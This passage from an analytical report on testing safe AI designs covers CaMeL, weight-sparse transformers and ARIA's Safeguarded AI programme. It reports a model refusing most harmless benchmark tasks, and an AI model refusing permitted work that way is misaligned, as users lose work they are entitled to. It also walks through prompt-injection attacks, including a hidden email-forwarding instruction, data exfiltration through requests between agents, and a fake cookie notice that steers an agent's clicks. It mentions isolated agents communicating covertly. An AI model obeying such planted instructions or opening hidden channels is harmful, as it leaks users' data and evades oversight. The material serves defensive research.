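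Long jobs can also become riskier as they go on, for example because the assistant's notes grow confused. If the risk of a violation rose evenly from 0.1% at the first step to 0.5% at step 100, about 26% of 100-step jobs would contain a violation. A team that measured only first steps would have forecast 9.5%. Testers should therefore run jobs at their full intended length and record the step at which each failure happens.

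Dependence between checkers' errors increases risk more when several checkers must all fail before harm occurs. If two checkers each miss 1% of dangerous actions independently, both miss about one dangerous action in 10,000. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about one in 200, which is 50 times as often.

Independence also requires that components influence one another only through the channels their designers intended. In August 2026, METR found that AI agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another. A team should look for unintended channels, such as shared files or error messages, in the assembled system. It can also plant a harmless code word in one service and check whether it appears in another that should have no access to it.

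### What a deployer gains by loosening the constraint

To measure how tempted operators would be to drop the limits or the human review, a team can loosen these controls in stages in a secure setting and record the value of the work, its cost and any violations at each stage. The figures below are invented and assume that a completed task is worth $20 to the deployer.

| Setting | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Violations | Net value per task before harm |
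|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits, people review every plan | 71% | $5.00 | 0.3% | $9.20 |
| Permission limits, people review a tenth of plans | 72% | $2.30 | 0.4% | $12.10 |
| Permission limits, no review | 72% | $2.00 | 0.6% | $12.40 |
| No limits, no review | 76% | $1.80 | 3.0% | $13.40 |

The deployer's choice depends on how much of the harm it pays for. If each violation costs it $20, removing all the safeguards is the most profitable option. Above about $42 per violation, keeping the permission limits is more profitable. At $100, the deployer would keep the limits and drop the review, though this is only about 10 cents more profitable per task than reviewing a tenth of the plans.

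Other people may bear much more of the harm than the deployer. If each violation costs everyone combined $1,000, reviewing a tenth of plans is best, with a net value of $8.10 per task compared with $6.40 for no review. A modest fine or insurance discount could close a 10-cent gap. Full review would be much harder to sustain because it costs the deployer nearly $3 per task.

The team should repeat this measurement at each step of the ladder, because the incentive can change with scale. A ten-minute review adds little to a day-long job but more than triples the length of a four-minute one. If larger models make fewer obvious mistakes, reviewers will also catch less, and operators will see less reason to pay them. But operators can have more reason to keep permission limits if a more capable model finds useful ways to work within them.

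Competition adds to this pressure. Fortune reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told OpenAI's chief scientist that other companies might adopt less readable architectures even if OpenAI went no further, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. Korbak and colleagues suggest milder measures. A developer that adopts an architecture without readable reasoning could record the decision in the model's published safety documentation, and a developer could return to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training.

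### How far a trend can be trusted

Some critics argue that tests on weaker systems cannot show whether much stronger ones are safe. If a planner can exploit a flaw in its checker only at $10^{25}$ FLOP or above, a curve fitted to results from smaller models will forecast no violations, however many tests the team runs on them.

Even a property that changes visibly can be hard to forecast. A team that knew only the controllability of GPT-5.5 Thinking (1.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (16.1%) could have forecast about 30% for the next model by extending a straight line in percentage points, or about 68% by extending one in log-odds. The second forecast is more than twice the first, and the team would have had no reason to prefer either. Astra's actual figure was 60.9%, but three models are too few to establish which curve is right, and the releases were not equal steps in scale.

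Theory can narrow the doubt by identifying what a safety property depends on. Korbak and colleagues' argument assumes that dangerous tasks are too hard to complete without written reasoning, so testers can track the longest task a model completes without any. If a kind of sabotage takes five hours of skilled work, and models can do three minutes of such work without writing anything down, monitoring has some margin. If that length grows tenfold with each new model, the margin lasts for two more models. This is a realistic concern, since OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that Astra may have brought such an increase. The forecast also depends on the theory, and an architecture that can reason at length between written words would remove the theory's main premise.

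Theory helps more when the safety property does not depend on the model's cooperation, as with a permission system written in ordinary code. A strong model might still find flaws in that code, but testers can investigate this before the design is scaled up. They can replace the services inside the coding assistant with the strongest conventional model available, instruct it to break out, and see whether the permissions hold. This tests the permissions against a more capable model than any in the team's own scaling series, but not against stronger models that may be built later.

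The objection rules out any claim that a design will stay safe at every scale, but a limited forecast can still be useful. A team whose held-out model used ten times as much compute as the rest of the ladder has some basis for a forecast across another factor of ten, and much less for a factor of 1,000. The team should state that limit and name the changes that would invalidate the forecast sooner, such as a new method of reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in task length or a sharp rise in what the model can do without written reasoning. After any of these, the team would have to test the design again before relying on it.

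## Two designs that have been measured against a baseline

Researchers have compared at least two safety-motivated architectures with conventional systems in published experiments. CaMeL puts ordinary language models inside software that limits what an outsider can make them do. It can already do some useful work, although it completes fewer tasks than a conventional system and costs several times as much to run. Weight-sparse transformers change the network itself so that people can trace how it reaches an answer. They need at least 100 times the compute of a conventional model, so for now they are research tools.

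### How CaMeL handles a task

A conventional agent reads its user's request and the contents of emails, web pages and files as one stream of text. It has no reliable way to tell which instructions come from the user, which makes prompt injection possible. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed CaMeL to keep the user's request separate from the other text (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design using the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

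1. A "privileged" language model reads the request but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns Bob's address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
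4. The interpreter stores the address and labels it as untrusted too, because it came from the email. These labels, called capabilities, record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a security policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contains a hidden line telling the assistant to forward all the user's mail to a stranger. The privileged model never receives that line, so its program has no forwarding step. The quarantined model might follow the line, but it can only return an address, so an attacker can at most make it return the wrong one. Willison's 2023 proposal had the two models but no labels, and it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL's policy check prevents that.

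*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step to the program. This is an unusually clear safety property with a clear threat model. The attacker controls some of the data that tools return, but not the user's request, the privileged model or the policies. The guarantee also does not depend on either model recognising an attack, which matters because most defences that rely on a model's judgement have failed adaptive tests.

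### What the guarantee leaves out

An attacker can still supply false information. If the email gives the wrong time for the meeting and the program copies it into the reminder, Bob will get a misleading message even though nothing violated the plan. The guarantee also does not cover a privileged model that writes a harmful program without an attacker's influence.

Somebody has to write and maintain the security policies. Strict policies produce many requests for approval, and Willison worries that tired users will approve everything. Human review of plans has the same weakness if the reviewer stops reading them.

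The interpreter also has flaws. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one, found by other researchers, in how it tracks labels. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is absent, the variable can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on the email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexibility makes programs hard to analyse before they run, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

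### Task success and running costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, in settings such as office work and banking. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that an agent built on GPT-4o-mini completed 48.3% of the tasks without protection and 35.4% with CaMeL. The attack success rate fell from 30.7% to zero. If the agent attempted each of the 97 tasks once with CaMeL and once without, the 95% interval on the 12.9-point loss would run from roughly zero to 27 points. The benchmark is therefore too small to show that the loss from using CaMeL is within a margin of a few points, or how far it exceeds that margin.

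Estimates of the extra computation CaMeL requires differ widely. *DRIFT* reports 6.09 million tokens with CaMeL and 0.82 million without it, a ratio of 7.4. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller increase on the median task with GPT-4o, and *AttriGuard* (2026) found larger increases when it measured agents under attack.

| Measured in | Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
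| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o | 2.8 times | 2.7 times | Not given |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 times | 6.9 times | 7.4 times |
| *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6 times | 28 times | 14.4 times |

Part of the spread may come from retries. The original CaMeL software tries again when a program fails, so a model that writes faulty programs would use many more tokens. A median also doesn't reflect the few tasks that use the most tokens. Whatever the true figure, these studies compare CaMeL with agents that use far fewer tokens, so the comparisons are not matched on token use.

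All three of these papers propose a competing defence, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL well, and its drawbacks may look larger than they are. They also had no reason to make CaMeL look secure, which makes their low attack figures more convincing. *CapLite* (2026), which also proposes a competing defence, tested 15 small models and recorded only 20 successful attacks on CaMeL in 13,935 attempts.

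*CapLite* also gives an idea of how much this security reduces task completion. Three looser defences completed between 5.9 and 11.6 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite did, but they let through 214, 435 and 676 attacks, while CapLite let through none. CapLite completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens. If other teams confirm this, much of CaMeL's token use comes from the way its designers built it and not from the level of protection.

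### Stronger models

Stronger models seem to lose less capability. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent directs four specialists. Applying CaMeL to every agent lowered task success by 21.6 points on average. The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points, which implies an average of about 27 points for the other three. These figures exclude 29 tasks that were impossible to complete as written.

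Most of the failures happened because the privileged model has to finish its program before it sees any data. A conventional agent that opens a file and finds a reference to a second file can open that one too. CaMeL can do this only if the program already allows for it. In some runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued as if it had the right data. Better planners anticipate more of these cases, which probably explains why stronger models lose less performance. However, the five models come from three companies and are not a single family tested at different scales, so the size of the trend is uncertain.

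CaMeL's measured safety benefit also varies between models. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. "Multi-CaMeL" is their extension of CaMeL.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
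| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test could not show any advantage from adding it to that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as immunity, because adaptive injection attacks in a large public competition had succeeded against every frontier model tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may have had a low attack success rate because it was too weak to carry out an attacker's instructions. It completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks.

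According to the paper, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. But the paper also reports a 69.1% success rate for the model without CaMeL, which is impossible if it refused more than half of the same tasks in the same configuration.

### When protected agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a team of agents can fail even when CaMeL protects each one. Their system had an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends messages. The user asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database telling the system to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

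The database agent returned the records, and neither its planner nor the orchestrator's planner read them. But the orchestrator's program inserted a summary of the records into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats any request from the orchestrator as coming from its user, so its planner treated the planted instruction as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. The attack succeeded even though each agent followed a plan based only on input it treated as trusted.

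The paper proves that any hierarchy of two or more such agents can fail in this way if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents are free to use tool results in their requests to one another. This is a concrete example of what critics of bounded services predicted, that an assembled system might exceed its limits even though each part passes its own tests.

With CaMeL on each agent, only 0.2% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded on average, because they were not designed to exploit requests between agents. Little of the risk would have been visible from the benchmark alone. But every attack that succeeded did exploit such requests, and an attacker who knew the design could do so on purpose.

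Multi-CaMeL gives each request one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planner cannot read the data channel. None of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate of attacks of this kind is about 0.3% per model.

On AssetOpsBench, the second channel lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this loss modest and note that the confidence intervals overlap for every model. But if two systems have independent results on 112 tasks and a success rate of, say, 70%, the confidence interval on the difference between them extends 12 points either way, so an extra loss of ten points for one model would be easy to miss.

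### Using a computer screen

CaMeL has greater drawbacks and gives weaker protection when the agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. A policy can govern a tool that sends email because the tool's effect is clear, but a click might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is at that point on the screen. The planner must also account for screens whose contents it never receives.

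*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design by having the program query a quarantined vision model about what is on the screen before each action. The resulting plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved some small open models by up to 19%, perhaps because the added structure helped them plan.

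Foerster and colleagues also attacked their own system by placing a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to a site the attacker had chosen. This attack, which they call branch steering, leaves control-flow integrity intact because it uses a step already in the plan. The same guarantee protects users much less when every action is a click, so a claim about CaMeL should specify the kind of work as well as the model.

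Both follow-up studies share authors with the original CaMeL paper. These researchers published successful attacks on their own design, which counts in their favour, but a team with no stake in CaMeL or a rival design would still be a better judge of CaMeL's drawbacks.

### An early attempt at readable networks

Researchers cannot directly measure how well people understand a network, as testers can count forbidden emails in a log, so they have to choose a substitute measure. A design can score better on that measure without becoming easier to understand. Anthropic encountered this problem in 2022 with an architecture called SoLU.

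A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what it does. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the activation function, the calculation that determines how strongly each neuron responds. Their version is

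$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x)$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, and softmax turns that list into shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs taking most of the total. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A signal spread evenly, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. The network therefore has a reason to give a concept its own neuron.

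On its own, the change made models perform like conventional ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's values, and the drop in performance disappeared. In models of 10 million to 50 billion weights, SoLU matched conventional models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size and slowed training by less than 1%. Few safety-motivated designs have come this close to a zero alignment tax over such a wide range of model sizes.

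To measure readability, some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron and decided within a minute or two whether one rule explained at least 80% of the cases, without knowing which model the neuron came from. In models of up to 40 layers, the share of readable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, the 95% interval on that nine-point gain extends about 17 points either way, so the largest model may not have improved.

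The gain in the smaller models was also partly misleading. LayerNorm had restored performance, but it could also amplify weak signals that SoLU had suppressed, so the network could keep using concepts spread over many neurons. The reviewers looked only at strong activations, so they would have missed this. For example, one neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after LayerNorm many of its weaker activations were unrelated to either word.

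Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility in the original paper. They later added that they had become more pessimistic about the measure and that it was probably a poor guide for designing architectures. Their experience suggests that testers should check whether a change that restores a safer design's performance also provides a way around its constraint.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most of the weights are zero. Each model starts dense. After every training step, the algorithm keeps the largest entries in each table of weights and sets the others to zero. It keeps fewer entries as training proceeds, usually over the first half of the run. In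 the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a quoted string with a single or double quotation mark, whichever opened it. To find the part of the network responsible for a task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could reach a loss of 0.15 with every other component frozen at its average value. A loss of 0.15 means giving the right answer a probability of about 86% on a geometric average. These components and the connections between them form a circuit, whose size is the number of connections. The researchers averaged the sizes over all the tasks.

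Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second so that the model can choose the matching closing mark.

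Gao and colleagues made several checks that the SoLU study lacked. When they removed the circuits from the full models, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the models did depend on them. They also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model decides how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause an error. It did, and long lists also caused errors in similarly capable dense models. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a reviewer's impression that a neuron makes sense.

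The factor of 16 is harder to interpret. In a dense model, all components that can connect do. If 20 components feed into 20 others, a dense circuit has 400 connections, while a sparse circuit with the same components might have 25. Part of the improvement therefore follows from how the researchers define size. They also removed whole components rather than single connections, though they admit that removing connections would be better. Doing so might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones. A more direct test would compare how accurately people predict each model's mistakes after studying it for the same amount of time.

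*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides some support using a different measure. It examines single weights in the model OpenAI released, another sparse model, and dense models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. This makes it less likely that the improvement comes only from counting connections.

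### The cost of sparsity

Gao and colleagues compared models with equal loss, not equal compute. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense one of similar ability, both to train and to run. With equal compute, the dense model would be far more capable.

Some of this inefficiency could be reduced. For example, many neurons stop working during training, and better methods might prevent that. But part of it comes from the chips. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks of numbers and about 60 trillion on everything else, including the scattered weights of a sparse model. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind cannot match the efficiency of dense ones and are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

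The trend with size is encouraging within a narrow range. When the researchers made the models wider and kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became more capable and their circuits smaller. Removing more weights at a fixed width made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. More training data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable.

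Larger models may also do things that have no short explanation. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and complexity rose quickly even among these. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and those of the bracket circuit have 283. Gao and colleagues expected the bracket circuit to be hard to trace without examples of the task to guide the search.

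They therefore suggest using sparse models to study conventional ones. In an early experiment, they trained a small sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second example worked less well. If researchers could do this for deception or refusal in a large model, they could get the safety benefit without deploying a sparse model.

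### Larger readable models

In *Steerling-8B* (2026), the start-up Guide Labs announced a much larger model, which it describes as interpretable by design. The model has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company says it can trace any token the model writes to the input, to concepts people understand and to the training data. It also says that users can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model, and that performance is "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

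Four months later, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) made the bolder claim that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased training compute by a factor of 1,000. If this is right, it contradicts the usual assumption that making a model interpretable must reduce its performance, and it would be the most important result in this area for anyone who wants a competitive design.

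Guide Labs made these measurements itself, and no outside evaluation appears to have been published. "Within range" doesn't specify the size of the gap, and comparing models by number of tokens doesn't account for differences in data quality. In an online post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a sceptic argued that the company seems to train the model's internal signals to match labelled concepts. If so, the labels could look right without affecting the model's decisions. This is one person's reading of an announcement, but SoLU shows why the worry is reasonable. An outside team could test it by suppressing a concept that supposedly caused an answer and checking whether the answer changes as predicted, using random concepts suppressed by the same amount as a control.

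### The completed checklist

Neither CaMeL nor weight-sparse transformers test the full services proposal or cognitive emulation. CaMeL separates planning from reading, as a system of services might, but one general model still plans every task. It also protects only against outsiders, not against a planner with its own goals. Weight-sparse transformers make some computation readable, but training still determines what that computation is. A network that closes brackets by averaging a signal does not reason in human steps and could not do the work of an organisation's staff. The table covers only what the studies described here have shown and left open.

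| Question | CaMeL: shown | CaMeL: missing | Weight-sparse transformers: shown | Weight-sparse transformers: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden instructions cannot add steps to a single agent's plan | Protection from false data, steered branches and a harmful planner | Circuits for simple tasks have about 16 times fewer connections | Evidence that smaller circuits help people find dangerous behaviour |
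| Baseline | The same model without CaMeL | A baseline that may spend as many tokens | A dense model with equal loss | A dense model with equal compute |
| Capability cost | About 13 points with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo; 21.6 points on average over five models on AssetOpsBench; roughly 3 to 28 times the tokens | A margin set in advance and enough tasks to test it | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | A way to make the cost competitive |
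| Stress tests | Fixed attacks almost never succeed; purpose-built attacks work on teams of agents and on screen use | A long adaptive test of the single-agent version against an equally tested baseline | Removing a circuit ruins the task; a circuit predicts new mistakes | Planted faults, and models trained to hide what they do |
| Scale | The two strongest models lose less capability | A scale ladder with a published forecast | Wider models improve in both capability and readability | Readable models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights |
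| Independent replication | Rival teams also find very few successful attacks | Measurements by a team with no competing design | A later study finds more readable weights than in dense models | A repeat of the circuit comparison by another team |

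## Stages, costs and independent checks

Neither CaMeL nor weight-sparse transformers have gone through every test that a full demonstration needs. A team can run these tests in four stages, moving to the next only when the results justify the expense. Running them all at full scale from the start would waste money, because many designs will fail in ways a cheap experiment can reveal.

| Stage | What it can establish | Rough cost | Who can pay | Result that should stop the work |
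|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prototype | The constraint works as described and causes the safety gain on simple tasks | £50,000 to £1m | A university group with a grant | Removing the constraint makes no difference to safety, or the system cannot do the tasks |
| Matched comparison at modest size | The safety advantage and the capability loss at one scale | £1m to £4m | A research institute or start-up | The loss is clearly larger than the margin, or attackers break the design as easily as the baseline |
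| Scale ladder with outside stress tests | How both quantities change with size | £15m to £25m | A government programme or an AI company | The safety advantage disappears in the held-out model, or the forecast cost at full scale is unacceptable |
| Near-frontier run | Whether the result holds in a system that people would choose to use | £100m or more | The largest AI companies, or several governments together | The system exceeds its violation limit, or outside evaluators cannot reproduce the result |

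These costs are estimates. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for alignment research are a useful guide to the cost of the prototype. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports a first round that averaged £450,000 per project and a planned second round with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

Computing power matters more in the later stages. If a training run achieves 40% of an H100 chip's top speed ($9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second) and a chip costs $2 an hour to rent (the 40% and the price are assumptions), a run of $C$ FLOP costs

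$$\text{cost in dollars} \approx \frac{2C}{0.4 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 3{,}600} \approx 1.4 \times \frac{C}{10^{18}}$$

Tuning two designs with 100 trial runs each at $10^{21}$ FLOP would then cost about $280,000. On a ladder that ends at $10^{24}$ FLOP, training each design three times at the largest size would cost about $8.4 million. A single run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost about $140 million. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which would cost about $3.3 million at these rates. Failed runs, reinforcement learning, staff and testing could easily double any of these figures.

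Suppose the four stages cost £0.5m, £3m, £20m and £150m per design, and a third of the designs that enter each of the first three stages pass it. The average cost per design is then about £9m, compared with £173.5m if every design went through all four.

Early tests can also reject good designs. A design with an 80% chance of passing each of the first three stages has only a 51% chance of reaching the last. Small-scale results are especially likely to mislead when a design's relative cost falls with size, as the transformer's did compared with older networks. The early stages should therefore stop only clear failures, and a borderline result should lead to a larger test at the same stage. A team that changes its design after a failure should start again with a prototype.

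### What Safeguarded AI planned to demonstrate

Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), published a plan for much of this sequence. The programme grew out of Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture. Its first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), aimed for a proof of concept in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain. The AI system would have to perform better and be more robust than existing operations, and full deployment would have to be worth billions of pounds.

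Dalrymple considered ordinary testing inadequate for this purpose because testers can try only a finite number of inputs. He wanted a "quantitative safety guarantee", a proven limit on the chance of harm under every starting condition the modellers consider plausible. In one example, the system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

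A "gatekeeper" would enforce the guarantee as in the Open Agency Architecture, and a separate program would check a proof before the system could be used. Adapted frontier models would help people write the world model and the specification, and would also search for the proof. People would review every change to the world model or specification. A training process would produce a controller simple enough to verify.

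The programme had three parts, each intended to answer an objection:

- Scaffolding would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Experts in fields such as energy would get tools for writing models and specifications, along with a language for proofs.
- Machine learning would answer the claim that a provably safe system would not be economically competitive. The team would train a controller for a complex simulated system, prove limits on its behaviour and show that it performed better and coped better with adverse events than uncertified alternatives.
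- Applications would answer the claim that nobody would use such a system. An organisation would have to run one in actual production.

Dalrymple also wanted application areas with an existing method to compare against and problems ranging from almost trivial to larger than anyone could currently handle. This would have let the programme scale up by problem size, rather than by model size as most AI research does.

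The thesis set a much lower standard of competitiveness for the world as a whole. In its simplified model of strategic competition, developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems if the transition took less than 15 years and those systems delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. According to a later edition of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), people currently expected 3% of the value after 30 years of research, while the hope was that the real figure would be 20% after ten years. These figures are assumptions, and no company would accept the alignment tax they describe unless its competitors had to accept it too.

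The machine-learning part would have come closest to a matched comparison. In April 2025, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a total of £1m to plan the work over three and a half months. One nonprofit would then receive £18m to carry it out. Applicants had to propose a measure for each technical objective and establish a baseline with off-the-shelf tools. They also had to forecast how those measures would change over two years, taking account of general progress in AI. ARIA reserved the right to fund nobody if no proposal was good enough.

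### What ARIA changed

The £18m call closed on 1 October 2025. ARIA had planned to tell applicants its final choice in December, but on 28 November it announced that it had stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the skills the £18m team was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team would be much less valuable. When he told colleagues that they would probably select no one, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately.

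ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. Nine UK teams had received funding under this part of the programme, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The second phase was meant to produce working products or real pilots in two to four fields by the end of 2027. Existing first-phase projects could still finish, and a few might receive extensions.

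ARIA made this second change for a different reason. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than giving people a general-purpose chat system. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this plan depended on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA concluded that progress had disproved this assumption, so it moved the applications work towards cybersecurity, where it considered the need most urgent.

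Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She moved the £18m into the tools for modelling and proof. She also gave up on an early international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, because such a consensus had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce software, hardware designs and other work that comes with proofs.

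### A change of strategy or a failed test?

None of these decisions is evidence that the gatekeeper design fails. The design would fail a test if a working system built to it missed a threshold. ARIA stopped the machine-learning phase before it chose a team, so nobody trained a controller, proved limits on its behaviour or compared it with an uncertified one.

Dalrymple's reason for ending the phase may even help the design, because a gatekeeper will be cheaper to build if general models learn to write proofs without special training. The open availability of dangerous AI reduces the good a gatekeeper can do, but it doesn't affect whether one would work. An electricity company could run a perfectly safe controller and still face attacks from people using other AI systems.

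The machine-learning phase was meant to answer the objection that provably safe systems would not be competitive. Because of the changes, nobody has tested that objection. The first-phase application teams have done useful preparation. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. But a model of a supply chain does not show that a verified controller would run it better than a conventional one.

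Conjecture's cognitive emulation project is harder to assess. Public sources do not make clear how much of the company's money went to it. Without a reported comparison or an announced decision to stop, outsiders cannot tell whether the project failed a test, changed direction or never got as far as testing.

### Scope, scale and red teams

Ammann measures progress in the new programme along two axes. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify. It extends from ordinary software to systems with uncertain surroundings, physical equipment and neural networks. Scale is how close verified work comes to real use, from toy examples up to maintained products that survive changes and attacks. (Scale in this sense has nothing to do with the size of an AI model.)

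The grid controller in the original plan would have required a large advance in scope, because it combined a neural network with physical equipment and unpredictable demand. The cybersecurity projects begin with code, whose behaviour people can specify much more completely, so their success would mostly show progress in scale. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would not show that anyone can build an adequate world model of an electricity grid or a hospital.

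Verification has been very labour-intensive. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20m call for cybersecurity projects, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. AI could reduce this labour considerably. On a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. These figures measure only whether programs meet their specifications, which may themselves be wrong.

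Proofs can also mislead if the threat model omits a route of attack or if the hardware behaves differently from what the proof assumes. ARIA therefore planned to pay a separate organisation £2m to £3m to attack the systems, while each building team would receive about £2.5m to £3.5m. No organisation can both build and attack. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the attackers have one week to break it, and the team spends the last week studying the attackers' report and choosing a new target.

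This arrangement has several features of a good adaptive test. The attackers can watch the whole development process, and they must document failed attempts and provide reproducible evidence of successful ones. They would cost 10% to 15% of the call's budget, a useful guide for planning outside stress tests. But one week is short, especially if the attackers have to cover several systems. They would also need to spend a similar week attacking conventional software that does the same job to learn whether verification made the difference.

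Ammann wants to keep adjusting the programme's ambitions to what AI can do, which makes sense for a funder in a fast-moving field. But when targets change every eight weeks, a team can miss one and then pick an easier one, and readers of its final report may never learn about the miss. ARIA could avoid this by publishing the target at the start of each cycle and the outcome at the end.

ARIA has since funded eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code used on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes these aims but gives no results yet. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

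### A moving baseline

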